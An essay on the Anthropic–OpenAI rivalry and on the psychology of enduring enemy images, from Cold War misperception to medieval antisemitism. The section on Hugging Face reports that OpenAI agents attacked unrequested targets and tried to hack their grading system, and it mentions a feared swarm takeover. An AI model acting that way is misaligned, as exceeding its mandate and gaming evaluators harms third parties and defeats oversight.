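In August 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude's programming interface. Anthropic said OpenAI's technical staff had broken its terms of service by using its coding tools before the launch of GPT-5. OpenAI replied that evaluating competitors' systems was "industry standard" and called the decision disappointing, since Anthropic could still use OpenAI's interface. International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI vs. Claude* (2026) notes that Anthropic promised to leave some access open for safety testing, so the two companies were not treating each other purely as enemies.

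Six months later Anthropic advertised to more than 100 million Super Bowl viewers. The Star's *Battle of the AI brands* (2026) describes one of the advertisements, in which a short man asks an AI trainer how to get six-pack abs and gets a sales pitch. The campaign targeted OpenAI, which planned to put advertising in ChatGPT, and Anthropic promised that Claude would never have any. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman called the campaign "funny" but "clearly dishonest" and said it misrepresented OpenAI's plans. Anthropic was right that ChatGPT would carry advertisements, but Altman could still be right that they would look nothing like the sketch.

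That same month, at an AI summit in Delhi, Prime Minister Narendra Modi encouraged the executives on stage to join hands. Altman and Amodei, who were standing next to each other, refused. The video spread widely. Their companies could still cooperate even if the two men dislike each other.

The dispute over the Pentagon was more serious. Anthropic had refused to lift its bans on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and as its relationship with the Pentagon broke down, OpenAI reached its own agreement. Amodei accused Altman of exploiting the dispute to help OpenAI. Altman said OpenAI's agreement contained protections on the same two subjects. They agreed on the order of events but disagreed about the motive, and hostile framing mainly affects how people judge motives. People could see the agreement as an attempt to preserve the limits by negotiation or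 as a company profiting from a competitor's principles, depending on whether they trusted Altman.

By June Anthropic and OpenAI were racing to list their shares. Anthropic announced a confidential filing with American regulators on 1 June and OpenAI followed a week later, each hoping to shape how investors would value the other. They also disagreed over how to count revenue. Anthropic counts everything its customers pay, including the portion it passes on to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI counts only what remains after it has paid Microsoft. Anthropic says its method is established practice because it is the principal seller and the cloud companies are distributors. OpenAI's chief revenue officer told employees that Anthropic's figures were inflated. She may have believed this, but according to two people who spoke to Reuters, her messages were meant to reassure staff demoralised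 by Anthropic's growth.

### Hugging Face and the essay

In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They went after targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system grading them. Similar but less severe incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

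The attack gave Anthropic, which recruits on being safer than OpenAI, its best argument yet, but Amodei did not use it that way. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published on 12 September, he wrote that it would be a mistake to dismiss the attack as one company's failure, and that every frontier developer should act as if it had happened to them. He attributed a rival's failure to a situation that all developers shared, which is the opposite of hostile framing. This was prudent as well as generous, because Anthropic's own incidents would have made a harsher essay hard to defend.

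Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. He also worried that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. He proposed that companies take enough time to make each system safe before moving on, and set out a three-step plan. First, companies would give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Next, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

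Altman said he agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and pledged that OpenAI would also bring in outside evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right". Hassabis, whose power OpenAI's founders had feared in 2015, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. These replies committed the three men to rather little. Amodei had asked for slower progress, but Musk thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

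### A fight over fluid equations

Four days before the essay, OpenAI had announced that its agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations for moving fluids can break down. The same day, Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, published related results and accused OpenAI of turning to the problem only after hearing about his work. His co-author, Levent Alpöge, works at Anthropic, but Buckmaster described their year of work as a purely personal collaboration using both companies' models, so this was not strictly a dispute between the two companies.

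The Pioneer's *OpenAI’s maths breakthrough claim has become a fight over credit and trust* (2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck twice proposed leaving Alpöge off a possible paper because of his employer. Bubeck calls the allegations "false and inflammatory" in Hindustan Times' *For 90 years, nobody could prove fluid equations always work*, and OpenAI denies any ties to the other research. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's breakthrough solution for the elusive Navier-Stokes problem overshadowed by plagiarism controversy* reports that an OpenAI mathematician told Buckmaster it would be useful to avoid competing, and offered him computing time. That could have been a friendly offer to combine efforts or a way to learn what a competitor's employee had found.

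OpenAI's own account is enough to show how rumours drive this rivalry. The company said it began the effort on 1 September, after hearing that someone had resolved two of the Millennium Prize problems, and had its result by 5 September. A rumour had also sped up the release of ChatGPT. Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, signed a declaration warning that competition among AI companies could damage their subject.

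The dispute suggests that the attack on Hugging Face, though alarming, had not made people around the two companies noticeably more willing to trust each other by early September. It cannot show that the new friendliness failed, because it began before the essay.

### What the companies carried out

The companies quickly stated their agreement but took longer to bring in evaluators. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given access to six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations on 16 November.

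| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six METR employees | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| Access | Broadly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk teams | Selected internal resources, depending on the assessment |
| Subject | Risks, incidents and safety practices in general | Agreed topics, such as one large training run |
| Publication | No prior approval, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions | Terms vary; OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information |

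Anthropic's terms come fairly close to what Amodei had proposed. METR's team has company computers, office space and internal tools, and Anthropic staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged information and details of how the models are built. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that METR can also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. But only METR has this level of access, and organisations in Anthropic's lowest tier still need the company's approval to publish.

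OpenAI's terms are narrower. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the commentator thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the agreements do not meet Altman's pledge. Apollo's assessment lasts four months and Transluce's six weeks. The evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of them is responsible for checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. However, OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may report any refusal to confirm information. OpenAI also calls the arrangement a first phase.

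Some of the strongest criticism came from three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, who saw the agreements as a retreat from the pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, recalled asking colleagues why outside auditors were still bargaining over small improvements in access when Altman had publicly promised outside assessors continued, employee-like access. Their dismissal may have biased the researchers against the company, but they had also seen some of the negotiations. So distrust of OpenAI in late 2026 had some basis beyond its competitors' claims, since a sceptic at Anthropic could point to evidence from inside OpenAI.

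It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's conduct was a response to Amodei. OpenAI tied the agreements to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which was voluntary and also called for independent assessments. California had sued the company that same week, citing 80 incidents that it said showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concluded that political pressure had forced OpenAI to act. OpenAI may therefore have accepted evaluators because of government pressure, without thinking any better of its rival.

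Reviewing progress in November, Amodei mentioned the evaluators, the accord and a new incident hotline between Washington and Beijing, but he did not claim that the companies had agreed to slow down together. As one would expect, in 2026 the companies had carried out mainly the part of the plan that required the least trust. Anthropic can let METR in whether or not OpenAI does the same, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers. Slowing the field is much closer to a shared goal, because neither company can do it alone. Whether pursuing such goals makes groups less hostile is a question for experiments.

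### Was China the common enemy?

Alarm about AI systems, not China, prompted the essay, but China still shaped the terms of its proposal. Amodei wrote that failing to build AI would place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers", and promised that pacing would not sacrifice America's lead. The companies he wanted to coordinate were in democratic countries. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also backed limits on chip exports, stronger protection against model theft and measures against unauthorised distillation. His November essay again asked Washington to seek coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

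These were settled views at Anthropic. In a paper on where the United States and China might stand in 2028, it had argued that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. The Decoder had called the thinking in a June essay by Amodei "Cold War logic in AI clothing". Anthropic also treated a Chinese company more harshly than an American one. It responded to OpenAI's alleged breach by restricting access, but complained to a Senate committee when it concluded that Alibaba was trying to extract Claude's capabilities. The alleged conduct differed, so the comparison only suggests that nationality mattered.

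Amodei's plan relies on the American lead over China. He thought that delaying critical capabilities by "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger. Yet Graylin put the lead at only two or three months in early 2026. If he is right, the United States could not slow down for a year and stay ahead unless China also slowed down or fell further behind for lack of chips. Alberto thinks China is too far behind for the slowdown to endanger Western dominance. If he is right, the United States could slow down for longer and stay ahead. Either way, a friendlier arrangement among American companies depends partly on holding back Chinese companies.

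That makes the third step harder. Alberto quotes a hostile response from the Global Times, which called the proposal an attempt to "exclude China from the global AI governance system". The newspaper ignored Amodei's stated wish to coordinate with Beijing, but a Chinese official could reasonably distrust an offer of partnership that begins with a promise to keep China behind.

There is less evidence that the other executives agreed because of China. Altman and Musk endorsed pacing in short public replies that did not mention a foreign rival. They may have taken the rivalry with China for granted, or the attack on Hugging Face may have been reason enough to agree.

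### Who gains when rivals get along?

Anthropic had already filed to go public when the essay appeared, and some readers took it for marketing. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* pointed out that the companies calling for restraint were also raising money to build more capable systems. A slowdown could also help the leaders by making it harder for anyone else to catch up, if OpenAI and Anthropic are making most of the progress at the frontier, as Alberto thinks. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work without giving up their commercial advantage.

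This is a good reason to look at what each company gave up. A company gives up nothing by praising a competitor's essay, but letting outsiders publish embarrassing findings that it cannot veto is a serious risk for any business, particularly one preparing to sell shares. Anthropic accepted more of that risk than OpenAI did, which makes pure marketing a weaker explanation for its decision, although a reputation for openness also helps it recruit. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue for its mission, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

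Friendlier competitors may also collude. American competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to restrict output, and an agreement to improve products more slowly could similarly leave customers paying the same price for a worse product. Amodei conceded that some useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" and would need government support. Shared safety tests are easier to defend than a private agreement to limit progress, especially if outsiders can see the results and new companies can meet the same standard. Some rivalry also helps safety. In Amodei's account, good practices spread because companies compete for recruits and customers.

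OpenAI and Anthropic showed little sign of colluding in 2026, when they were still fighting over revenue figures and racing to go public. By November, Amodei was asking for legislation that would require testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that build their successors. Large companies can lobby for rules that suit them, and critics have accused Anthropic of doing so. But a law would also bind companies that never joined any agreement, and it would not require Altman and Amodei to trust each other.

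## Why do people go on seeing an enemy after the rival changes?

People can go on seeing an enemy because they judge a rival's ambiguous actions by its past conduct. Most European statesmen did this after Prussia and its allies defeated France in 1871. Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor of the new German Empire, mainly wanted to protect what he had won, but for at least ten years they thought he was planning further aggression. Jervis (1968) points out in *Hypotheses on Misperception* that the evidence was ambiguous, because the manoeuvres Bismarck used to keep the peace looked much like the ones he had used to prepare for war.

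Psychologists use the term "enemy image" for the belief that a rival is hostile by nature rather than because of its circumstances. Several mechanisms can sustain this belief. Some involve no prejudice, and a few are hard to distinguish from good judgement.

### Seeing what one expects

Jervis, a political scientist, argued that decision-makers fit new information into their existing beliefs, especially if the information is ambiguous and they are confident in those beliefs. He drew on an experiment by the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Leo Postman, who briefly showed people playing cards, some in the wrong colour, such as a red spade. People needed a longer look to recognise the wrong cards than the normal ones, and sometimes took them for normal cards. Once they had identified one wrong card, they spotted others much faster.

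Nobody in that experiment had any reason to want spades to be black, so people can misread evidence without hatred or wishful thinking. Jervis thought that when expectations and desires conflict, expectations usually have more influence on how people interpret evidence. Officials can therefore want a rival to become friendlier and still miss the change. During the Vietnam War, American officials would have liked to believe that North Vietnam was about to negotiate, but they expected it not to, and they read ambiguous evidence that way.

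Jervis himself warned that governments differ from people looking at cards. Their rivals may try to deceive them, and they employ many people who can correct one another. They also employ people whose work depends on a threat. Jervis gave the example of the CIA, which would lose its special place in the American government if officials decided that espionage no longer mattered much to national security. Training may also make people more likely to see threats. In another experiment he cites, advanced police students saw more violence in ambiguous pictures than beginners did, although nobody could say which group was right.

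Jervis expected people to hold on to a belief more easily when contradictory facts arrive one at a time than when they arrive all at once. Suppose one of the two companies selling AI to hospitals publishes its safety tests in January, admits an outside evaluator in May and withdraws a misleading advertisement in September. Its rival's staff can treat each of these as a small exception and keep their opinion. If all three happened in the same week, the staff would find it harder to avoid asking whether they had been wrong.

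People also explain good and bad conduct differently. According to Jervis, we overestimate our influence when others do what we want, but usually attribute their unwelcome actions to forces inside them. Someone who reasons this way would take a rival's concessions as evidence that pressure works and its provocations as evidence of what it is really like. They could therefore watch the rival make concessions for years without thinking any better of it.

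### Dulles and the Soviet Union

John Foster Dulles, the American secretary of state from 1953 to 1959, is the standard example. Holsti (1962), in *The belief system and national images*, assumed that decision-makers act on their image of a situation, accurate or not, and that this image depends on their wider beliefs. He used Dulles's public statements to separate Dulles's overall opinion of the Soviet Union from his view of how hostile, strong and successful it was at the time. Dulles saw Soviet hostility rise and fall, but his overall opinion hardly moved, and he tended to associate a fall in hostility with Soviet weakness or failure. When the Soviet Union announced in 1956 that it would cut its forces by 1.2 million men, Dulles attributed the cut to economic need and suggested that the men might be put to work on weapons.

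*The self-sealing rhetoric of John Foster Dulles* calls reasoning "self-sealing" when the person making the argument can reinterpret any challenge to it as support. It analyses Dulles's rhetoric about the Soviet "peace offensive" after Stalin's death in 1953, Soviet efforts at disarmament, and his own policy of "brinkmanship", which meant going to the edge of war to make an opponent back down. In each case he tended to credit good outcomes to his own efforts and blame bad ones on things he could not control.

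Both analyses rely on Dulles's public statements, and a secretary of state may have reasons to sound harsher than he feels. Ullrich concludes in *American Perceptions of Destalinisation* that Dulles and President Eisenhower did change their view of the Soviet Union, but not until 1956, despite the enormous changes that began when Stalin died in 1953. A three-year delay could do a great deal of damage in AI, where a company may release several generations of models in that time.

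### Two countries with the same picture of each other

In 1960 Urie Bronfenbrenner, an American psychologist who spoke Russian, travelled around the Soviet Union talking to ordinary people. He reported in 1961 that their picture of America was a mirror image of the American picture of them. Each side thought the other was the aggressor and could not be trusted, and that the other's government deceived and exploited its people, who did not really support it.

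His conversations were not a survey, and Soviet citizens may have been careful about what they told a visitor. Even so, when people on both sides describe each other in nearly the same way, some of the description probably comes from being in a rivalry rather than from anything they know about the rival.

Two rivals may describe each other in the same terms without being equally wrong, as when a shopkeeper and a shoplifter call each other liars. *The Mirror-Image Fallacy* (Baroch, 1982), a Heritage Foundation report, attacked the habit of understanding the Soviet Union by analogy with the United States. It dismissed as illusions both the 1960s hope that the two systems would converge and the détente of the 1970s. Answering the report would require evidence about Soviet intentions, which the similarity between the two sides' descriptions does not provide.

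The political scientist Richard Herrmann developed a more precise account, called image theory. It holds that people form their image of another country from three judgements: whether its goals threaten or help their own, how powerful it is, and how advanced its culture seems. They see an enemy when a country's goals seem threatening and its power and culture seem roughly equal to their own. If the threatening country seems stronger but less civilised, they see a barbarian. If it seems weaker and less civilised, they see a dependent they can control or exploit. They see an ally when a country has similar power and culture and compatible goals.

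According to image theory, people can come to see a rival as an enemy even if the rival has not become more hostile. An American who had thought of Chinese developers as imitators could start to see them as enemies simply because they had nearly caught up.

Once people see a rival as an enemy, they can use that image to fill in what they do not know. They often assume that everything the rival does follows from one plan. Jervis likewise thought that people see others as more centralised and disciplined than they are. In the late 1880s, German and American agents in Samoa behaved provocatively while their governments were trying to settle a dispute over the islands. Each government assumed that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's behaviour was official policy, so both became more suspicious. Similarly, an OpenAI researcher's tactless message to a mathematician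 could persuade Anthropic's staff that everyone at OpenAI behaves that way.

### Our love and their hate

Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014), in *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, tested how people explain aggression by their own side and by the other. They randomly assigned 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate what motivates either their own party or the opposing one when it engages in conflict. They then asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians why many Israelis supported bombing Gaza and why many Palestinians supported firing rockets into Israel. All participants rated two motives, love of the group's own people and hatred of the other side. The Americans used a scale from 1 to 7, and the Israelis and Palestinians used one from 1 to 4.

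| Who answered | Whose motives | Love | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Americans | Own party | 4.47 | 3.63 |
| Americans | Opposing party | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 |
| Israelis | Palestinians | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 |
| Palestinians | Israelis | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All three groups thought that love motivated their own side more than hate did, and that hate motivated their opponents more than love did. However, Palestinians' ratings of love and hate as motives for their own side were almost equal. The researchers suggest that open anger may be more acceptable in a group that has less power.

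In a further survey of 498 Israelis, those who attributed Palestinian violence more to hatred were less willing to negotiate (a correlation of −0.23) and somewhat less willing to vote for a peace deal (−0.15). They were also more likely to believe that Palestinians cannot change their basic character (0.27). These correlations are modest, and even the largest accounts for only about 7% of the differences in people's answers. But believing that a group cannot change would let people go on seeing an enemy after the group's behaviour changes, because they would have to explain the new behaviour as temporary or fake.

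The basic finding has held up. Hughes and Stewart (2025), in *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias*, found a large asymmetry in two samples of 635 and 641 Americans, and found it again when they retested 500 people from the second sample three months later. People who felt more threatened by the opposing party judged its motives more harshly, but they did not judge their own party's motives more kindly. Neither study was preregistered, and the threat measure cannot show whether feeling threatened makes people see hatred or seeing hatred makes them feel threatened. The two parties were also in conflict throughout, so the three-month result is little evidence of what would happen after a conflict ended.

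In another study, Waytz and colleagues offered some Americans money for judging the opposing party's motives accurately. Without the offer, people rated hatred as a motive at 5.27 and love at 3.89. With it, they rated hatred at 4.35 and love at 4.70, which reversed the usual pattern. This suggests that many people could imagine kinder motives when they had a reason to try, though they may simply have guessed that a generous answer would pay better. The offer also made people a little more optimistic about a political agreement, but it did not significantly increase their willingness to negotiate.

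### A good plan from the wrong side

In reactive devaluation, people rate a proposal lower because a rival made it. Maoz, Ward and colleagues tested this in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (2002) by keeping a plan the same and changing its supposed source. In the first study, Israeli Jews read a real plan written by the Israeli side and liked it less if they thought it came from the Palestinians rather than their own government. In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when they thought it came from the other side.

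Political views made a difference too. The Israeli government of the time was dovish, meaning it favoured compromise. When the researchers attributed a proposal to it, Arabs and hawkish Jews thought the proposal was relatively bad for their own people and good for their adversaries, but dovish Jews did not. So people can think less of a proposal because it comes from their own government, if they distrust that government enough. A third study looked at whether people interpret the same terms differently depending on who offered them. A security clause, for instance, might seem like reassurance from a friend but a loophole from an enemy.

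A rival can affect how people judge a proposal even when their own side made it. In *The effect of news coverage concerning the opponents' reaction to a concession*, Israeli Jews read about a concession their own side had proposed, and their opinion of it depended on whether they were told the other side had accepted or rejected it.

This reaction can be reasonable. An experienced opponent that is eager to sign an agreement may have noticed an advantage the other side missed, particularly if the agreement is complicated. Knowing who wrote a plan also gives some evidence of how the author will carry it out. But the more carefully someone had read the Israeli-authored plan, the less its authorship should have mattered to her, because she would already know most of what it contained.

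The same design could work for AI companies. Researchers could show OpenAI's employees the proposal for outside evaluators under Amodei's name or Altman's, and do the same at Anthropic. If both staffs preferred the version with their own chief executive's name on it, some of the disagreement between the companies would be about who made the proposal.

### When friendly acts change nothing

Probability theory helps show when suspicion follows from the evidence and when it doesn't. Ruth is 80% sure that a rival company is hostile. The company then does something friendly, such as sharing a safety discovery. Ruth thinks there is a 90% chance that a peaceful company would do this and a 30% chance that a hostile one would.

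Of 100 companies that look like this one to Ruth, she expects 80 to be hostile, and 24 of those would share the discovery. She expects the other 20 to be peaceful, and 18 of those would share it. Since 24 of the 42 companies that share are hostile, Ruth should now be 57% sure that her rival is hostile. This calculation uses Bayes' rule, a rule for how far to change a belief after seeing new evidence.

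Simon also starts at 80%, but he thinks a hostile company would fake the gesture just as often as a peaceful one would make it sincerely. In his calculation, 72 of the 80 hostile companies share the discovery, along with 18 of the 20 peaceful ones. Of the 90 that share, 80% are hostile, exactly as before. If the rival keeps making similar gestures, and each one counts as separate evidence, their beliefs in its hostility look like this:

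| Friendly acts so far | Ruth | Simon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 57% | 80% |
| 2 | 31% | 80% |
| 3 | 13% | 80% |

Each act divides Ruth's odds that the rival is hostile by three but leaves Simon's unchanged, so more gestures of the same sort won't persuade him. He would have to see something that a hostile rival would be less likely to do than one that isn't hostile, for example because faking it would require too great a sacrifice.

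Simon's arithmetic is correct, and he may be right about the rival. A company that wanted to win trust and then abuse it would make plenty of friendly gestures that give up little. But suspicious people rarely accept what follows from his view. If hostile and peaceful companies share discoveries equally often, they also withhold them equally often, so Simon learns nothing when a rival refuses. He is being inconsistent if he ignores sharing but treats a refusal as strong evidence of hostility. Ruth can count a refusal against the rival, because 56 hostile companies and only 2 peaceful ones in her imagined group would refuse. After a refusal, she should be about 97% sure that the rival is hostile.

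Ruth can go wrong in another way. Suppose the rival is late with a safety report, and that hostile and peaceful companies are equally likely to be late. She should stay 80% sure that the rival is hostile. But because she already expects hostility, she assumes that the company has refused to share the report, and she moves to 97%. She has used her suspicion twice, first to decide what happened and then to decide what it means. Jervis gave much the same warning, that events often give a decision-maker's image of a rival less independent support than she realises. After enough late reports, Ruth could become certain that the rival is hostile without having any new evidence.

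People may also keep their precautions after their beliefs change. Even at 57%, Ruth might stay cautious, because trusting a hostile rival could be much worse than offending a peaceful one. Jervis thought decision-makers could reasonably weigh the risks this way. A government that keeps its export controls after a friendly gesture may still have taken the gesture into account.

### How a bad rival excuses a risky choice

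A low opinion of a rival can make dangerous conduct look responsible. Suppose a company believes that its next model carries a 1% risk of disaster if released carefully and a 5% risk if rushed. It also believes that if it is careful, a reckless competitor will release first, with a 20% risk. Rushing then looks like the safer choice. If the company thought the competitor's risk was only 2%, rushing would look more dangerous, even though its own model was the same. If the competitor thinks the same way about the company, both will rush, each believing that this is the safer choice.

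The Cold War offers some evidence that governments reason like this. The political scientist James Richter argues that both superpowers treated their rivalry as zero-sum and feared that any accommodation would encourage the other to demand more. He says these beliefs hampered negotiations and led to heavy military spending and long wars in places of doubtful strategic importance. His account is plausible, but both governments had other reasons for these policies, so it is hard to tell how much the fear contributed.

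The experimental evidence is weaker than one might expect. Waytz and colleagues found a correlation between seeing more hatred in the other side and being less willing to compromise. When the researchers shifted people's beliefs by paying them to be accurate, willingness to negotiate did not clearly increase.

People may also come to see a rival as hostile because they want to justify their own actions. Waytz and colleagues compare their finding to earlier work on how people deny that outsiders have kind motives in order to justify harming them. Similarly, an executive who has already decided to skip a safety test has a reason to think the worst of her competitors. So when a company cites China or a rival laboratory to defend a risky decision, the hostile belief may have caused the decision, or the company may have adopted the belief to excuse it. The belief looks more like an excuse if the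 company described its rival as reckless only after choosing to hurry.

### What should change people's minds?

These accounts mostly agree about what will fail. A conciliatory speech is easy to fake. People can explain away small favours one at a time, and they see a concession made under pressure as weakness. They will also be less likely to support a sensible plan if they know the rival proposed it. Even a real change of heart may achieve little if the rival expresses it in these ways, and the rival could then conclude that its critics will never be satisfied.

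People should respond more when several facts contradict their image of the rival at once, when the rival does things a hostile one would avoid, and when they stand to gain from being accurate. They might also accept a useful proposal more readily if it came from a neutral author or their own side. The accounts differ over what would happen if the competition disappeared. Image theory implies that people would drop the enemy image once they thought the two sides' goals were compatible, but the cases of Bismarck and Dulles suggest that this judgement can come years late.

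Jervis recommended that decision-makers work out in advance which evidence would count for and against their beliefs. Anthropic's leaders could write down what OpenAI would have to do to earn more trust, and OpenAI's could do the same for Anthropic. A leader who later dismissed an item on the list would at least have to explain why. Jervis also advised leaders to keep people's careers and identities from becoming tied to a particular view of a rival. That would be difficult at a company that recruits by being safer than its competitors.

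Jervis's other suggestion was to have staff look for evidence that supports the unpopular conclusion, ideally staff who believe it. This works against complacency as well as hostility. Jervis thought the attack on Pearl Harbor might have been less of a surprise if someone in Washington had been assigned in 1941 to argue that Japan would attack there.

### Suspicion as correct learning

People who distrust a rival may have learned to do so from experience. American Heritage's *Which Way America Dulles Always Knew* points out that Dulles had hoped for cooperation with the Soviet Union after the Second World War. He became suspicious largely after the Yalta conference of 1945, when those hopes collapsed, and some militant anti-communists at first accused him of underestimating the danger. Psychologists use Dulles to illustrate a fixed image of an enemy, but he had formed that image by changing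 his mind. He can still be criticized for being slow to change it again.

Jervis also criticized scholars who saw the Cold War as a spiral of misunderstanding. He thought they had assumed, with little evidence, that the Soviet Union acted mainly out of fear. Someone who believes a government is aggressive has good reason to suspect its proposals, and that suspicion needs no special psychological explanation. Decades later, in *Psychology and Security*, Jervis thought it quite possible that neither a friendlier nor a tougher American policy would have ended the Cold War peacefully any sooner. As long as the Soviet economy was growing and Soviet leaders believed in their system, better understanding would not have removed the basis for the conflict.

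Some stubbornness is useful, because an astronomer who gave up a good theory at every odd reading would discover very little. But it can also lead to mistakes. In 1795 the astronomer Lalande noticed that a star seemed to have moved. He thought this was impossible, so he crossed out the observation and missed the chance to discover Neptune. Jervis thought that people err more often by clinging to a belief than by dropping it too soon, and that leaders tend to see other states as more hostile than they are. He offered both as hypotheses based on his reading of history, and did not count the cases.

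A person can be right about a rival without being open-minded. In the 1930s, Winston Churchill fitted each ambiguous German action into his existing view of Hitler, just as Neville Chamberlain fitted it into a more hopeful one. Churchill was right about Hitler, but Jervis saw no sign that he had treated the evidence more openly than Chamberlain had. A study would have to look at both reasoning and results to find that the two men shared this fault and that Churchill was nonetheless right.

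Researchers would therefore need to measure both bias and accuracy to tell them apart. They could ask officials or employees to estimate how likely a rival is to take certain actions, and how likely those actions would be if the rival were hostile and if it were peaceful. After the events, they could check whether people changed their minds as much as their own estimates required. People who changed their minds readily after bad news but hardly at all after equally informative good news would be biased, even if the rival turned out to be dangerous. The researchers could then compare the forecasts with what the rival did. If it took about 70% of the hostile actions to which people had given a 70% chance, their suspicion was accurate.

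Motives are harder to check, because a group's account of itself is not neutral. Waytz and colleagues use "bias" to mean a tendency to answer in a certain way, which might not be an error. One way to test motives is to watch what people do with money. In *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, Weisel and Böhm had sports fans and supporters of political parties play games in which they could keep their money, use it to help their own group, or use it at the other group's expense. Earlier research had suggested that love of one's own group was the main motive in such conflicts. Weisel and Böhm found that hatred of the other group could matter too, depending on how much enmity there was between the groups, whether hurting the other side meant harming it or only denying it a benefit, and whether the conflict was about morality.

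People who think their opponents hate them are sometimes right. A study could ask members of one group to predict how often the other group would choose to hurt them, then compare their predictions with the other group's choices.

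## Why do some hostile beliefs last for generations while others collapse?

A hostile belief can outlast the people who hold it only if others learn it. People learn such beliefs from parents, friends and colleagues, and from institutions such as schools, churches, newspapers and employers. How they learned a belief affects how it ends. Children who learn it at home may still hold it after the government changes, while people who repeat it only because everyone at work does may stop as soon as a few others stop.

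### How hostility passes from one person to another

Economists disagree about why parents teach their children to hate. *Persecution Perpetuated*, Voigtländer and Voth's study of antisemitism in German towns, describes models in which children imitate adults and parents want children who share their values, even harmful ones. In other models, parents put less effort into teaching a prejudice that would cost their children money. If those models are right, hostility should fade wherever it becomes expensive.

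Peers can also enforce a belief. In 1935 a Hamburg schoolgirl wrote to *Der Stürmer*, a violently antisemitic Nazi newspaper, to complain that classmates in Nazi youth uniform walked arm in arm with Jewish friends. When she confronted them, they told her to stop stirring up hatred. But other readers sent the newspaper the names of people who still talked to Jews or did business with them, so even someone without prejudice had a reason to drop a Jewish friend.

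Institutions can teach people to hate a group they have never met. England expelled its Jews in 1290 and had almost none for nearly four centuries, yet the English still thought of them as criminals in league with the Devil. In Germany, churches displayed obscene carvings of Jews, and passion plays often portrayed them as the killers of God. Until 1968, the Bavarian town of Deggendorf held a yearly celebration of its 1337 attack on the local Jewish community.

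Small losses of hostility add up over generations. If each generation keeps a share r of the previous one's hostility, r^n of it remains after n generations. With r = 0.9, hostility halves in about 6.6 generations, or roughly two centuries if a generation is 30 years. With r = 0.5, it halves in one generation.

| Share each generation keeps | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 | After 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
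| 0.95 | 95% | 77% | 60% | 38% |
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 35% | 14% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.0002% |

The formula leaves out institutions that keep adding hostility. Suppose each generation keeps half of its parents' hostility, but schools and newspapers add 10 points. Starting from 100, hostility falls to 60, 40 and 30, then levels off near 20. Without the schools and newspapers, it would fall to 50, 25 and 12.5 and continue towards zero. So a belief can last indefinitely if an institution keeps teaching it, even if parents are bad at passing it on.

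### Six centuries in German towns

The best-known evidence that hostile beliefs can last for many generations starts with the Black Death, which killed between a third and half of Europe's population from 1348 to 1350. Many Christians accused Jews of causing it by poisoning wells. The pope intervened, and the medical faculties of Paris and Montpellier declared the accusation false, but people in many towns still murdered their Jewish neighbors.

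Voigtländer and Voth found 325 German towns that had Jewish communities both during the plague and between the world wars, and that have clear records of whether a pogrom took place. In 235 of them, townspeople attacked Jews during the plague. The researchers then compared how people in those towns and in the other 90 behaved nearly 600 years later.

| Antisemitism in the 1920s and 1930s | Towns without a plague pogrom | Towns with one |
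|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi share of the vote in May 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jewish residents | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns where attackers damaged or destroyed the synagogue in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

When Voigtländer and Voth combined their measures into one, towns with a medieval pogrom scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher than towns without one. (A standard deviation measures how much towns typically differ from the average.) Comparing neighbouring towns, usually about 20 miles apart, gave similar results.

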